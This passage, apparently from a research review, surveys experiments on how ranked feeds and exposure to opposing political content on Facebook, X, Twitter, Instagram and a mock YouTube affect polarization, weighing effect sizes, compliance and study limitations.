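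Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar tilt on X after the 2024 presidential election. They ran 1,120 accounts controlled by language models, each playing one of 14 invented Americans. Compared with the chronological feed, the ranked feed showed more right-leaning posts to both left-leaning and right-leaning accounts, and fewer left-leaning posts to the right-leaning accounts. Ranking therefore exposed left-leaning accounts to more opposing content and right-leaning accounts to less.

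Facebook's ranking may have favored liberal news in 2020. Messing interprets data from González-Bailón and colleagues as showing that the ranking gave both liberals and conservatives more liberal news than their connections had shared. If so, it added opposing content for conservatives and agreeable content for liberals. A platform-wide average can miss this if the two effects cancel out.

### Posts that clash with a user's values

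In the most recent study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X promotes posts that fit what users say they care about. They recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each person's "Following" feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow, and their "For You" feed, which X ranks.

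Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's work, including tradition, caring, dominance and hedonism. A language model labelled the values each post expressed. The researchers then estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that X would promote a post from a followed account into "For You". They did not measure posts from strangers, which "For You" also contains.

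They correlated each person's ranking of the values with the order in which X promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order, −1 the reverse order, and 0 no relationship. The accounts people followed matched their values moderately well, with an average correlation of 0.302. The values X promoted were slightly opposed to theirs, at −0.150. X gave the largest boosts to posts about following rules, security in society and tradition, and it demoted posts about caring and dependability.

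The mismatch was mostly among Democrats, whose average correlation was −0.229, compared with −0.041 for Republicans. A replication found averages of −0.199 for Democrats and 0.037 for Republicans. The party gap is therefore better established than the claim that X works against everyone's values. Participants in both parties underestimated the mismatch, thinking on average that X promoted values a little like their own. The result also fits an experiment in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), where feeds that users ordered by chosen values had no correlation with the engagement-based order.

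Content that clashes with a user's values is different from content that opposes their politics. Suppose a Democrat cares deeply about tolerance and has little interest in dominance. A fellow Democrat's post gloating over a humiliated opponent would clash with her values, while a Republican's post about looking after elderly neighbours would fit them. Many posts that express values aren't political. Milli and colleagues measured the political side of posts directly, so their study is better evidence that ranking can promote politically opposing content.

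### The reply loop

Epstein and colleagues propose that X shows users more of the content they argue with. When a user replies to object to a post that offends her, the system wrongly treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows her more posts of that kind. She replies to some of those as well, which leads the system to show her still more.

The researchers observed part of the first step. Over 24 hours, participants mostly liked and reposted posts that fitted their values. The posts they replied to fitted less well, with a correlation of 0.056 for Republicans and −0.070 for Democrats. Stanford HAI's summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), overstates this by describing users as more likely to engage with content they disagree with. That pattern appeared only in replies, and only among Democrats. The evidence is also thin, because the study analysed 961 reactions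 from 149 people, and only about 65 of those reactions (6.8%) were replies. The study labelled the values in the original posts, not the tone of the replies, so it is an inference that the replies were angry.

Twitter's 2023 ranking code supports the second step because it weighted replies heavily. The highest ratio that Epstein and colleagues cite gives a reply 27 times the weight of a like. At that ratio, raising the predicted chance of a reply from 1% to 3% adds as much to a post's score as raising the predicted chance of a like by 54 percentage points. A few angry replies could therefore have a large effect on ranking, if they change the system's predictions and if X still used similar weights in late 2024.

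Epstein and colleagues did not track whether a person's feed changed after a reply, and they call for an experiment to test this. The party gap may have other explanations, such as X promoting posts about tradition and security to everyone, or conservative posts being more plentiful. Morosini and colleagues ran accounts that never wrote replies, yet the left-leaning ones still got extra right-leaning posts. The accounts' own replies can't have caused that, although other users' replies might have.

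The best support for the loop comes from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes him as saying, in response to the study in August 2026, that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". According to Bier, X had changed the system the month before so that a predicted reply counted 15 times as much when the post came from a friend, and this cut infuriating posts by about 90%. If he is right, the loop was real, and X could weaken it by changing whose posts gain most from a likely reply, without specifically hiding opposing posts.

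## Does following or reading the other side make people more hostile?

Most psychology experiments on backfire showed people a few arguments in one sitting. On social media, people see opposing content over weeks, mixed with other posts and usually associated with a party or familiar outlet. Several field experiments came closer to these conditions by having people follow or read the other side in daily life. Those that measured dislike of the other side found no reliable increase. One experiment on Twitter found that Republicans' opinions became more conservative, and it remains the best evidence that exposure to the other side can backfire.

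In these experiments, researchers randomly decide who receives an offer or request, but not who complies. They therefore report both the average effect on everyone they asked, including those who refused, and the effect on those who complied. The second is roughly the first divided by the share who complied. If an offer raises average dislike by one point and half of people accept it, the effect on those who accepted is two points. This assumes that the offer had no effect on people who refused.

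### A month of opposing tweets

In October 2017, Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018, *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*) surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. A week later, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $11 to follow a bot, an automated account that would repost 24 messages a day for a month. They did not tell participants what the messages would be about. Democrats got a conservative bot and Republicans got a liberal one. The bots drew on a list of 4,176 political accounts, including those of politicians, opinion leaders, media organisations and nonprofit groups.

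Participants could earn up to $18 more by answering weekly questions about the bot's messages. The bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before each weekly survey so that people couldn't look it up. About 65% of the Democrats and 57% of the Republicans who received the offer followed the bot. Only 66 of the 271 Democrats and 53 of the 181 Republicans who followed it read it closely enough all month to answer every question about its messages correctly.

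The study measured political opinion by agreement with ten policy statements on a seven-point scale. Republicans who received the offer ended up 0.12 points (0.11 SD) more conservative than Republicans who did not. Democrats who received it ended up 0.02 points more liberal than Democrats who did not, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

The Republicans did show a backfire effect, but in their views on issues. This is the attitude polarization that the paper's title refers to. The main results include no measure of how they felt about Democrats.

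The reported effect on Republicans also grew with compliance, from 0.19 points for those who followed the bot all month to 0.31 for those who answered some of the questions correctly and 0.60 for those who answered all of them. This increase comes mostly from how the effects were calculated, so it is weak evidence that people who read more moved further. The 53 Republicans with perfect answers were about 17% of those who received the offer, and dividing the offer's effect of 0.12 points by 0.17 gives about 0.7, close to the reported 0.60. That calculation credits the whole effect to those 53 people and assumes the bot had no effect on followers who missed even one question, so 0.12 is a much safer estimate.

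The difference between the parties is also less certain than it looks. Bail and colleagues had predicted that conservatives would react more strongly, but a clear effect in one group and an unclear one in another don't prove that the groups differ. Judging by the published figures, the backfire was 0.10 points larger among Republicans than among Democrats, with a margin of error of about 0.10.

Bail and colleagues could not tell what caused the effect. Republicans may have reacted to seeing more politics of any kind, or more messages from women and ethnic minorities, which the liberal bot reposted. They may also have resented hearing from political elites, who are more polarized than ordinary voters. A comparison group that followed a bot from its own side would have helped separate these explanations, but the experiment didn't have one.

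### News outlets in the Facebook feed

Levy (2020), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, measured dislike as well as opinions, and interfered much less with participants' behavior. He recruited 37,494 American adults through Facebook advertisements in February and March 2018. At the end of a survey, he offered one group subscriptions to four liberal outlets, including MSNBC and *The New York Times*, and another group subscriptions to four conservative outlets, including Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal*. A third group received no offer. He told participants that subscribing could expose them to new perspectives, but he didn't pay them to subscribe. Facebook then chose which of the outlets' posts to show, and participants could ignore them or unsubscribe.

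Of the people offered opposing outlets, 48% subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered like-minded ones. People tended to pick outlets they considered moderate or close to their own views. Liberals mostly avoided Fox News and preferred *The Wall Street Journal*.

A smaller group let Levy record the Facebook feeds they saw on a computer. Over two weeks, being offered opposing outlets added an average of 31 posts from those outlets to a person's feed, and being offered like-minded outlets added 64. People offered nothing saw about 2,300 posts of all kinds. Facebook's ranking accounted for about 40% of the gap between the two offers in how often people saw the outlets they were offered, more than any other factor. Even so, people offered opposing outlets visited those outlets' websites 79% more often than people offered nothing, about three times in two weeks compared with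 1.7.

About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a final survey. Levy combined five measures of affective polarization into one index, including the feeling thermometer, whether participants thought the other party had any good ideas, and how upset they would be if their child married one of its supporters. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 standard deviations (SD) lower on the index than people offered like-minded ones. For those who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.06 SD.

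On the thermometer alone, the gap between ratings of the two parties was 0.58 points narrower for everyone offered opposing outlets and 0.96 points narrower for subscribers. By Levy's benchmarks, the first figure equals the amount this gap grew among Americans in one to three years of the period from 1996 to 2016, depending on which survey respondents he counts. The thermometer result is less certain than the result for the whole index because chance could more easily have produced it.

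Offering people liberal or conservative outlets did not change their political opinions. Levy asked participants 20 questions about political issues and figures in the news, and the two groups differed by 0.005 standard deviations. He also checked whether some participants had moved toward the outlets they were offered while others had moved away, and found no sign of this.

The main weakness is the comparison group. If people offered opposing news end up less hostile than people offered like-minded news, the reason may be that like-minded news made its readers more hostile. Comparing each group with the people who received no offer suggests that most of the difference came from opposing news reducing hostility. But people with no offer were more likely to complete the final survey (49% compared with 46%). When Levy allowed for the worst distortion this could have caused, the range of possible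 effects included zero. It is therefore uncertain whether opposing news reduced dislike or simply didn't increase it, as like-minded news may have. Each group had more than 5,000 people, though, so the study would probably have detected a large increase in hostility from opposing news.

Levy suggests that people came to understand the other side's reasons without adopting them. Suppose a liberal supports a climate bill because it would cut emissions. A conservative outlet convinces her that the bill would also raise prices. She cares more about emissions, so she still supports it, but she no longer thinks its opponents must have bad motives. Consistent with this explanation, the largest change was in how hard participants found it to see things from each party's point of view. Levy found little sign that they had learned more about news events or come to see the other party as less extreme.

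He also estimated that a Facebook feed with equal amounts of news from each side would narrow the thermometer gap by almost four points. That estimate extrapolates far from a small and uncertain effect. When Nyhan and colleagues changed Facebook feeds directly, they found no measurable effect on affective polarization.

### Six articles from the other extreme

Casas and colleagues tested for backfire among people reading some of the most partisan sites on the other side, where they thought it was most likely. They assigned 639 Americans to read six political articles over twelve days and gave 319 others no task. Liberals read articles from Breitbart, *The American Spectator* and The Blaze, while conservatives read *Mother Jones*, Democracy Now and *The Nation*. Every other day, participants chose an article from one of the sites, pasted in its address, wrote a short reaction and rated the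 article's quality.

The researchers counted a task as complete only if the article came from the right site and was about politics, and the participant wrote a reaction to it. By that standard, between 65% and 70% of the 639 participants completed each task. Browsing records suggest most of them read the articles. They spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on these pages, compared with 40 seconds on news pages in general.

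The final survey reached 505 people from the reading group and 279 from the control group. The readers' views had not become more extreme on the economy, climate change, guns, immigration or Donald Trump. They felt no colder toward the other party or the other ideological camp, were no more likely to call its members stupid or mean, and did not say they understood them less. People with strong political identities showed no backfire effect either. Those who completed at least five of the six tasks became more moderate on gun control.

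However, readers became slightly colder toward people who disagreed with them about immigration, and they reported understanding opponents on climate change and the economy less well. They were also more likely to call people with opposing views on the economy stupid. These effects were between 0.1 and 0.3 SD. The researchers made at least 21 comparisons, covering seven groups of opponents and three kinds of measure, so about one would look statistically significant by chance. None of the effects remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. But all of them were in the direction of more hostility, so it is worth measuring feelings about opponents on particular issues again in a larger sample.

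The sample size also limits the precision of the other results. With 505 people in one group and 279 in the other, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about ±0.15 SD, though adjusting for people's earlier answers would reduce it. The experiment could have detected a large backfire, but it could easily have missed an effect as small as the one among the Republicans on Twitter.

The written reactions help explain why the reading had so little effect. At least half of the reactions to every site except *The American Spectator* were neutral or positive, and fewer than 10% of participants used uncivil language. One participant was irritated that "crap like this is even given a platform". A Democrat who already respected Ben Stein read an article by him and gained "a new grain of respect for Trump". A Republican agreed with a proposed tax credit for people whose housing costs more than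 30% of their income. Only 20 to 25% of readers thought that the articles from Breitbart, The Blaze or Democracy Now contained false or made-up information.

On average, readers rated the sites' positions between 3 and 4 on a seven-point scale of extremity, so sites that researchers place at the edges of American media seemed fairly moderate to opponents who read them. But participants chose the articles themselves, so a liberal on Breitbart could avoid the ones most likely to enrage her. They also knew that researchers would read their reactions, and people may be less polite when they reply to a stranger in public. None of these experiments measured whether participants wrote more abuse online.

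### Changing the homepage or the channel

In *The consequences of online partisan media* (2021), Guess, Barberá and colleagues changed people's default settings and left the rest of their browsing alone. The experiment had 1,037 participants from a nationally representative panel and ran during the 2018 midterm campaign. According to the University of Illinois' *Partisan media sites may not sway opinions, but erode trust* (2021), the researchers asked a third of participants to make Fox News their browser's homepage for a month and another third to do the same with the left-leaning HuffPost. The rest changed nothing. The researchers also asked people in the first two groups to follow their assigned outlet on Facebook and subscribe to its newsletters.

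Records of about 19 million web visits showed that the changes in people's news reading outlasted the month, persisting for at least eight weeks. In Princeton University's *Consuming online partisan news leads to distrust in the media* (2021), Andrew Guess compares the homepage to a nudge and suggests that platforms could use similar defaults to promote nonpartisan sources.

The changed settings did not polarize participants, but they reduced trust in the mainstream press. This is only indirect evidence about opposing content, because the researchers assigned outlets without matching them to people's politics. Some Republicans got Fox News and others got HuffPost, so the average result combines the effects of like-minded and opposing news. The loss of trust does show that a partisan source can do damage that researchers would miss if they asked only about the two parties.

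In September 2020, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested much greater exposure by paying regular Fox News viewers to watch up to seven hours of CNN a week for a month. The viewers learned things that Fox News had covered less, including about the pandemic, and some of their attitudes became more moderate. The Republicans on Twitter had moved in the opposite direction, although both groups were conservatives paid to take in content from the other side.

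In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) exposed people in Türkiye to online news from across the political divide for seven months. Participants read more of the outlets assigned to them and showed signs of becoming more moderate in their political views. Many people in Türkiye distrust media aligned with the state, so this was a harder test than studies in the United States of whether people will read the other side at all.

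### How the results compare

The table leaves out the television and Turkish experiments and shows effects on everyone the researchers assigned, including people who did not comply.

| Experiment | Content and duration | Compliance | Opinions on issues | Dislike of the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail and colleagues | 24 opposing tweets a day for a month | 65% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans followed the bot | Republicans 0.11 SD more conservative; no clear change among Democrats | Not among the main outcomes |
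| Levy | Subscriptions to up to four opposing outlets, with a survey after two months | 48% subscribed to at least one | No detectable change | 0.03 SD lower than with like-minded outlets |
| Casas and colleagues | Six articles from very partisan opposing sites in twelve days | 65–70% for each article | No detectable change | No change toward the other party; small increases toward some issue opponents, possibly due to chance |
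| Guess, Barberá and colleagues | Fox News or HuffPost as homepage for a month | News reading changed for at least eight weeks | No polarization | No polarization |

The Facebook and Twitter results conflict less than Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues suggest, largely because the two studies measured different outcomes. Levy's participants on Facebook came to dislike the other party slightly less, while Bail's Republicans on Twitter became more conservative. The same person could change in both ways. The difference in outcomes does not explain why opposing content shifted Republicans' opinions on Twitter but had no such effect on opinions in the other experiments.

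### Why might Twitter have been different?

Levy suggests that opposing politicians and commentators upset people more than news outlets do. This fits the idea that people resist a message to stay loyal to their group, because a senator represents the other party more directly than a newspaper does. However, the bots also reposted media organisations, and the Democrats saw just as many conservative politicians without clearly changing their views. Extreme content can't be the whole explanation either, since exposure to Breitbart and *Mother Jones* did not backfire. None of these experiments tested Levy's suggestion directly by showing similar people the same arguments from politicians and from news outlets.

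The number of opposing messages is a poor explanation on its own for why the experiments' results differ. Perhaps people tolerate a little opposing content but resent a lot of it. The Twitter bot posted about 720 messages in a month, while Levy's offer added only about two opposing posts a day, although he could not count those that people saw on their phones, and Casas and colleagues assigned just six articles. The television experiment is the best evidence against this explanation, because its participants watched several hours of CNN a week, which is a lot, and it made them more moderate. The Turkish experiment lasted seven times as long as the one on Twitter and also found moderation. The amount may still matter for tweets, which give a reader less context than a news programme does.

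The experiments also differed in how much choice they gave people. In Levy's experiment, a conservative who gets angry at MSNBC could decline a free subscription to it, so the people most likely to react with hostility may never have seen the content. In the Twitter experiment, participants agreed to follow the bot before they knew its politics, and they could lose money by ignoring it. Levy notes that they were also asked to turn off Twitter's ranking algorithm so that they would see the bot's messages. Casas and colleagues paid people to read particular sites and found no backfire, but those readers could choose which articles to open. Choice therefore plausibly explains part of the difference in results. It is also the difference that matters most for a recommender system, because a platform that inserts opposing posts gives users less choice than one that offers them a subscription.

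Finally, chance may explain part of the Twitter result. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Bail and colleagues registered their hypotheses in advance, and if the bot had no effect, a difference as large as the one among Republicans would appear in only about one in 125 experiments. But the estimate comes from 542 Republicans, and its margin of error runs from about 0.03 to 0.21 points on the seven-point scale. An effect near the bottom of that range would still be backfire, but too small for the experiment by Casas and colleagues to have detected.

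## What happens when the mix of views in a feed is changed?

Supporters of diverse recommendations usually have in mind a platform that changes the mix of views in a feed without asking users to follow anyone new or read anything in particular. Experiments with such changes on Facebook, Instagram, X and a copy of YouTube found no detectable change in how much people dislike the other side. The clearest shift in political opinion was on X, where the ranked feed moved people to the right.

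### Fewer like-minded posts on Facebook

In the most direct test, Nyhan and colleagues recruited American users through invitations at the top of their Facebook feeds, and 23,377 of them completed at least one survey after the 2020 election. From 24 September to 23 December, Facebook demoted posts from politically like-minded friends, Pages and Groups in about half of these users' feeds. This applied to all posts from these sources, political or not, and participants did not know whether their feeds were affected. Earlier work had linked like-minded content to polarization, so the researchers reduced it instead of increasing it to avoid the risk of making anyone more polarized.

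| Source of the posts | Share of the ordinary feed | Share of the changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| No clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |

Like-minded posts fell by about a third, but posts from opposing sources replaced only two fifths of them. An average participant saw about 71 posts a day from opposing sources instead of 55. Most of these posts were not about politics. If about 7% of them were political, as in the median user's feed, the change added roughly one political post a day from opposing sources. By comparison, the bots in the Twitter experiment by Bail and colleagues posted 24 messages a day.

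The share of posts in participants' feeds that Facebook's software classed as uncivil also fell slightly, from 3.15% to 2.81%, and the share from sources that repeatedly spread misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55%. The like-minded posts that disappeared must therefore have been uncivil more often than the posts that replaced them.

The surveys covered eight attitudes:

- affective polarization
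- ideological extremity
- positions on issues
- views of social and political groups
- vote choice and views of the candidates
- beliefs about election misconduct and the result
- views of the electoral system
- respect for election norms

None of the eight outcomes changed detectably. Seven of the estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The eighth, for vote choice and views of the candidates, was 0.056 SD and less precise. The researchers also estimated 272 effects in subgroups, such as strong liberals, strong conservatives and people who knew little about politics. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

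This result counts against both the hope that a more mixed feed would reduce dislike and the prediction that opposing content makes people hostile. The evidence against increased hostility is weaker than one would expect from the sample size, because the experiment changed several things at once. Seeing more of the other side could have made people slightly colder toward it, while seeing less partisan anger from their own side made them slightly warmer, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

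### What people did with the posts that remained

Participants clicked on, liked, shared and commented on fewer like-minded posts in total because they saw fewer. But they engaged at a higher rate with those they did see. The rate rose by 0.04 SD for clicks and likes, and by 0.13 SD for comments and reshares. Participants engaged more with opposing posts in total, but slightly less per post.

Nyhan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm cannot fully counteract people's tendency to seek out content they agree with. That may be right, but the ranking could also raise the engagement rate for like-minded posts and lower it for opposing ones, even if nobody's behaviour changed. When Facebook demotes all like-minded posts, the ones most likely to stay in the feed are those with the highest predicted engagement, such as a close friend's wedding photos. The opposing posts that replace the rest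 had previously ranked too low to appear.

With the new mix, time spent on Facebook fell by 0.02 SD, too little to distinguish from zero. Participants also did not report reading more like-minded media elsewhere to compensate. However, most of the opposing posts probably came from friends and Pages that users had already chosen, so these results are weak evidence of how users would react to posts from strangers.

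### A feed in chronological order

In the same three months, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones (*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on both platforms and were less active. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences, and less uncivil content.

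Issue polarization, affective polarization and political knowledge did not change significantly. According to Reason's *our news feeds ourselves* (2023), the researchers concluded that their findings "rule out even modest effects" of ranking on individuals over the period.

The experiment is less useful as a test of opposing content. *Disaggregating 'Ideological Segregation'* points out that, according to the supplement to the experiment's paper, people with the chronological feed saw more political content from like-minded sources than people with the ranked feed did. They also saw more from mixed sources and spent less time reading their feeds.

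### Did Meta change the feed during the experiment?

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) criticised the study in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* because the ranked feed changed while the study was running. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" measures, including temporary changes to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes in their paper. For part of the study, the comparison group therefore had a version of Facebook's ranking that was meant to show less untrustworthy news than usual.

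Using a separate dataset from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy content's share of news views fell by about 24% after the election. Guess and colleagues had reported that the ranked feed contained 40.9% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. If the emergency measures caused the whole fall and applied throughout the experiment, the usual ranked feed would have contained only about 22% less than the chronological feed. The usual difference was probably larger than 22%, because the fall began on 3 November, more than a month into the experiment. The two teams also defined untrustworthy content differently, and the timing alone doesn't prove that the emergency measures caused the fall.

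Guess and colleagues had acknowledged in their paper that their results might have differed under another ranking system. They also published a reply to the criticism, Courthouse News reports. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had disclosed the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Meta said it had been open about them. Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reports that the journal decided the paper needed no correction, and that Meta and its research partners denied that the company had any control over the conclusions. Under the project's terms, Meta could not censor findings and the academics had the final say over the text, according to the Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms*.

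Despite the criticism, because users were randomly assigned, the experiment still shows that a chronological feed and the feed Facebook used that autumn had similar effects on attitudes, but not how a chronological feed compares with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month. The problem is less serious for the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, because Facebook ranked both groups' feeds and the emergency measures presumably affected them equally.

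### Turning X's ranking on and off

Facebook's users had been using a ranked feed for years before researchers turned the ranking off. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) also tested what happens when people start using a ranked feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid American users of X to spend seven weeks on either the ranked "For You" feed or the chronological "Following" feed, assigned at random. Of the 4,965 people who completed the experiment, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The researchers worked without X's cooperation, so they relied mostly on participants' own reports of whether they had stuck to their assigned feed, and about 85% said they had.

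Among people who started with the chronological feed, those who switched to the ranked feed used X more than those who stayed (engagement was 0.14 SD higher). Their opinions on policy and current news were also 0.12 SD further to the right. For example, they gave higher priority to issues such as immigration and crime, and 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

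Their party loyalties and affective polarization did not detectably change. Milli and colleagues had found, on the same platform a few months earlier, that people felt worse about the other side immediately after reading posts from the ranked feed. If those reactions had built up, seven weeks should have produced a clear increase in dislike. They may fade quickly or be too small to affect a person's general view of a party.

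The rightward shift is not good evidence that opposing content persuades people. It came mainly from Republicans and independents, whose feeds already had about as many conservative political posts as other political posts. For Democrats, the ranked feed raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3%, a large relative increase, but their opinions hardly changed and showed no clear backfire. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably.

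The ranked feed also had a different mix of sources. News organisations' share of posts fell from 27% to 11%, while political activists' share rose from 22% to 27%. Either change could have influenced opinions even if the balance of left and right had stayed the same.

### Why turning the ranking off changed nothing

People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one did not move back to the left. Their overall opinions were only 0.017 SD more conservative than those of people who kept the ranked feed. This group was three times as large as the other, and the published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.04 SD. A full reversal of the 0.12 SD shift would therefore have been obvious.

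Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Suppose the ranked feed shows a user a post from a conservative activist she has never heard of, and she follows him. If she later returns to the chronological feed, she will still see his posts. Long-term users of the ranked feed have already followed accounts this way, so turning the ranking off stops new recommendations but doesn't remove those accounts from their feeds.

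The researchers found evidence for this in the lists of accounts that 2,387 participants followed. Among people who had started with the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not switch. The researchers also recorded what a smaller group would see on the chronological feed. That feed contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on the kinds of accounts people followed.

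Another possible explanation is that people who choose a chronological feed react differently to the same posts. These users were older and better educated, and they used X more for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers adjusted for such differences, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

If the explanation based on followed accounts is right, the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram could have missed an earlier influence of the ranking on attitudes. Participants may have already followed the Pages and joined the Groups that the ranking had recommended, so their attitudes could stay the same after it was removed. Experts quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) warn that the direction of the shift may be specific to X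 and to the United States in 2023. A ranking system that promotes whatever draws engagement could favour the left in a country where left-wing activists draw more engagement.

### Slanted and balanced video recommendations

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of changing platforms by building a site that looked like YouTube. It used real YouTube videos and recommendations on gun control or the minimum wage. In three of their four experiments, participants watched a video and then repeatedly chose the next from four recommendations, seeing up to five videos in total. A "slanted" system recommended three videos from the same side as the last one and one from the other side, while a "balanced" system recommended two from each. Liberals and conservatives always started with a video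 from their own side, and moderates started with one from a randomly chosen side.

The recommendations influenced what people watched. With the slanted system, liberals chose liberal videos 6 percentage points more often than with the balanced system, and conservatives chose liberal videos 12 points less often. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points. With either system, people chose videos from their own side slightly more often than they would have by chance.

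Participants' opinions mostly stayed the same. The two exceptions were in the third experiment. On a scale from 0 to 1, the slanted system left conservatives 0.03 points further to the right than the balanced system did, and it left moderates who started with a conservative video 0.05 points further to the right. In both groups, the people offered more opposing videos ended up less conservative. The experiments showed no detectable effect on affective polarization.

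The first video moved moderates' opinions when the later recommendations were slanted, which shows that the surveys could detect persuasion. A fourth experiment assigned people fixed sequences of minimum wage videos instead of letting them choose. Moderates moved toward the side they watched, but sequences that became more extreme had no more effect than those that didn't.

The effects on viewing time were inconsistent. In one experiment, moderates who started with a liberal video watched 7.3 minutes longer with the slanted system, but in another, moderates who started with a conservative video watched 4.9 minutes less with it. Liu and colleagues suggest that many of these "moderates" leaned liberal, so three more conservative recommendations may have put them off. On average, people spent only 23 minutes on the site.

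### How large an effect could these experiments have missed?

A finding of no detectable change leaves a range of possible effects, and the range differs between the studies.

| Experiment | Duration | What the result makes unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | Three months | A change in affective polarization of more than about 0.1 SD across all Facebook users |
| Guess and colleagues | Three months | "Even modest effects" on polarization, in the researchers' words |
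| Gauthier and colleagues | Seven weeks | A change of more than about 0.04 SD in an index combining party loyalty and affective polarization, judging by the published figures |
| Liu and colleagues | 23 minutes on average | Changes in policy opinions larger than about 0.02 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, depending on the experiment |

Nyhan and colleagues' results don't rule out an effect of 0.1 SD, or about 2.7 thermometer points, which is fairly large. But they calculated that they could have detected an effect of 0.019 SD, or about half a point, among their own participants. The range of possible effects is probably wider because weighting the answers to represent all Facebook users added uncertainty. The results therefore make a large backfire very unlikely in the wider population, but a small one remains possible, as does a small benefit like the 0.03 SD that Levy found with news subscriptions.

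These limits also apply only to the changes the researchers made. One extra political post a day from the other side may have no effect even if twenty would make people angry. Nyhan and colleagues warn that removing like-minded content may reduce polarization less than adding it would increase polarization. The experiments can't show what years of use have already done, although Nyhan and colleagues found no sign that the effect depended on how long someone had been on Facebook.

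In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed users' dislike of the other party in ten days by reranking hostile posts on X. This is evidence against one possible reason for the null results, that such dislike is too fixed to change in a few weeks.

### When everyone's feed changes

In all these experiments, the rest of the platform stayed the same. The experiment by Nyhan and colleagues changed the feeds of roughly one in 20,000 of the about 231 million Americans who used Facebook each month in late 2020. No politician or commentator would have noticed a difference in their audience, or had any reason to write differently.

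If Facebook changed everyone's feed, people might change what they post, and the new posts might then change readers' attitudes. Milli and colleagues note that the chronological-feed experiment could not capture this kind of effect. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, likewise argues that people learn from ranking which messages spread. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials depend on assumptions that social media often violates, especially when the question is about society as a whole. One such assumption is that changing one person's feed doesn't affect anyone in the comparison group.

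A platform-wide change could reduce hostility or increase it. A senator whose posts regularly reached the other side might tone them down to win a few people over, or make them more insulting because angry replies bring attention. Replies could also increase hostility. Suppose Facebook shows a Republican mayor's post to 200 more Democrats, and three of them write insults. The average Democrat's feelings about Republicans may not change, but the mayor and her supporters will read the insults and may come to dislike Democrats more. An experiment that surveys only the people whose feeds it changed would miss this.

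## Is it the disagreement or the insult that causes hostility?

Much of the opposing content that people see online is also contemptuous. In 2023, for example, Twitter's ranking promoted both opposing and hostile posts, so its effect on users' feelings could have come from either. If disagreement itself makes people hostile, a more diverse feed will increase hostility however carefully a platform selects the posts. If the insults cause the hostility, a platform could show more opposing content and leave out the abuse.

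### The same argument in two tones

The cleanest test is to keep an argument the same and change only its tone. For example, one group reads that rent control reduces the supply of housing, and another reads the same text plus a remark that only an idiot would vote for rent control. If people are assigned to the groups at random, a clear difference in how the groups feel afterwards must come from the remark.

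In *How Incivility on Partisan Media (De)Polarizes the Electorate*, Druckman, Gubitz and colleagues (2019) compared civil and uncivil coverage from partisan news outlets on each side. Incivility from the other side's outlet increased affective polarization, while incivility from people's own side reduced it by weakening their attachment to their own party.

Disagreement can also reduce liking without any insult. Takács and colleagues found this effect when students saw only a stranger's opinion, so tone is probably not the whole explanation.

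In *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023) showed 1,380 American partisans a fixed set of posts in different orders. Moving posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes down the feed reduced participants' animosity toward the other party by about 0.25 standard deviations. Reordering posts is a less clean test of tone than rewriting them, because the demoted posts differed from the others in both argument and tone.

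### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

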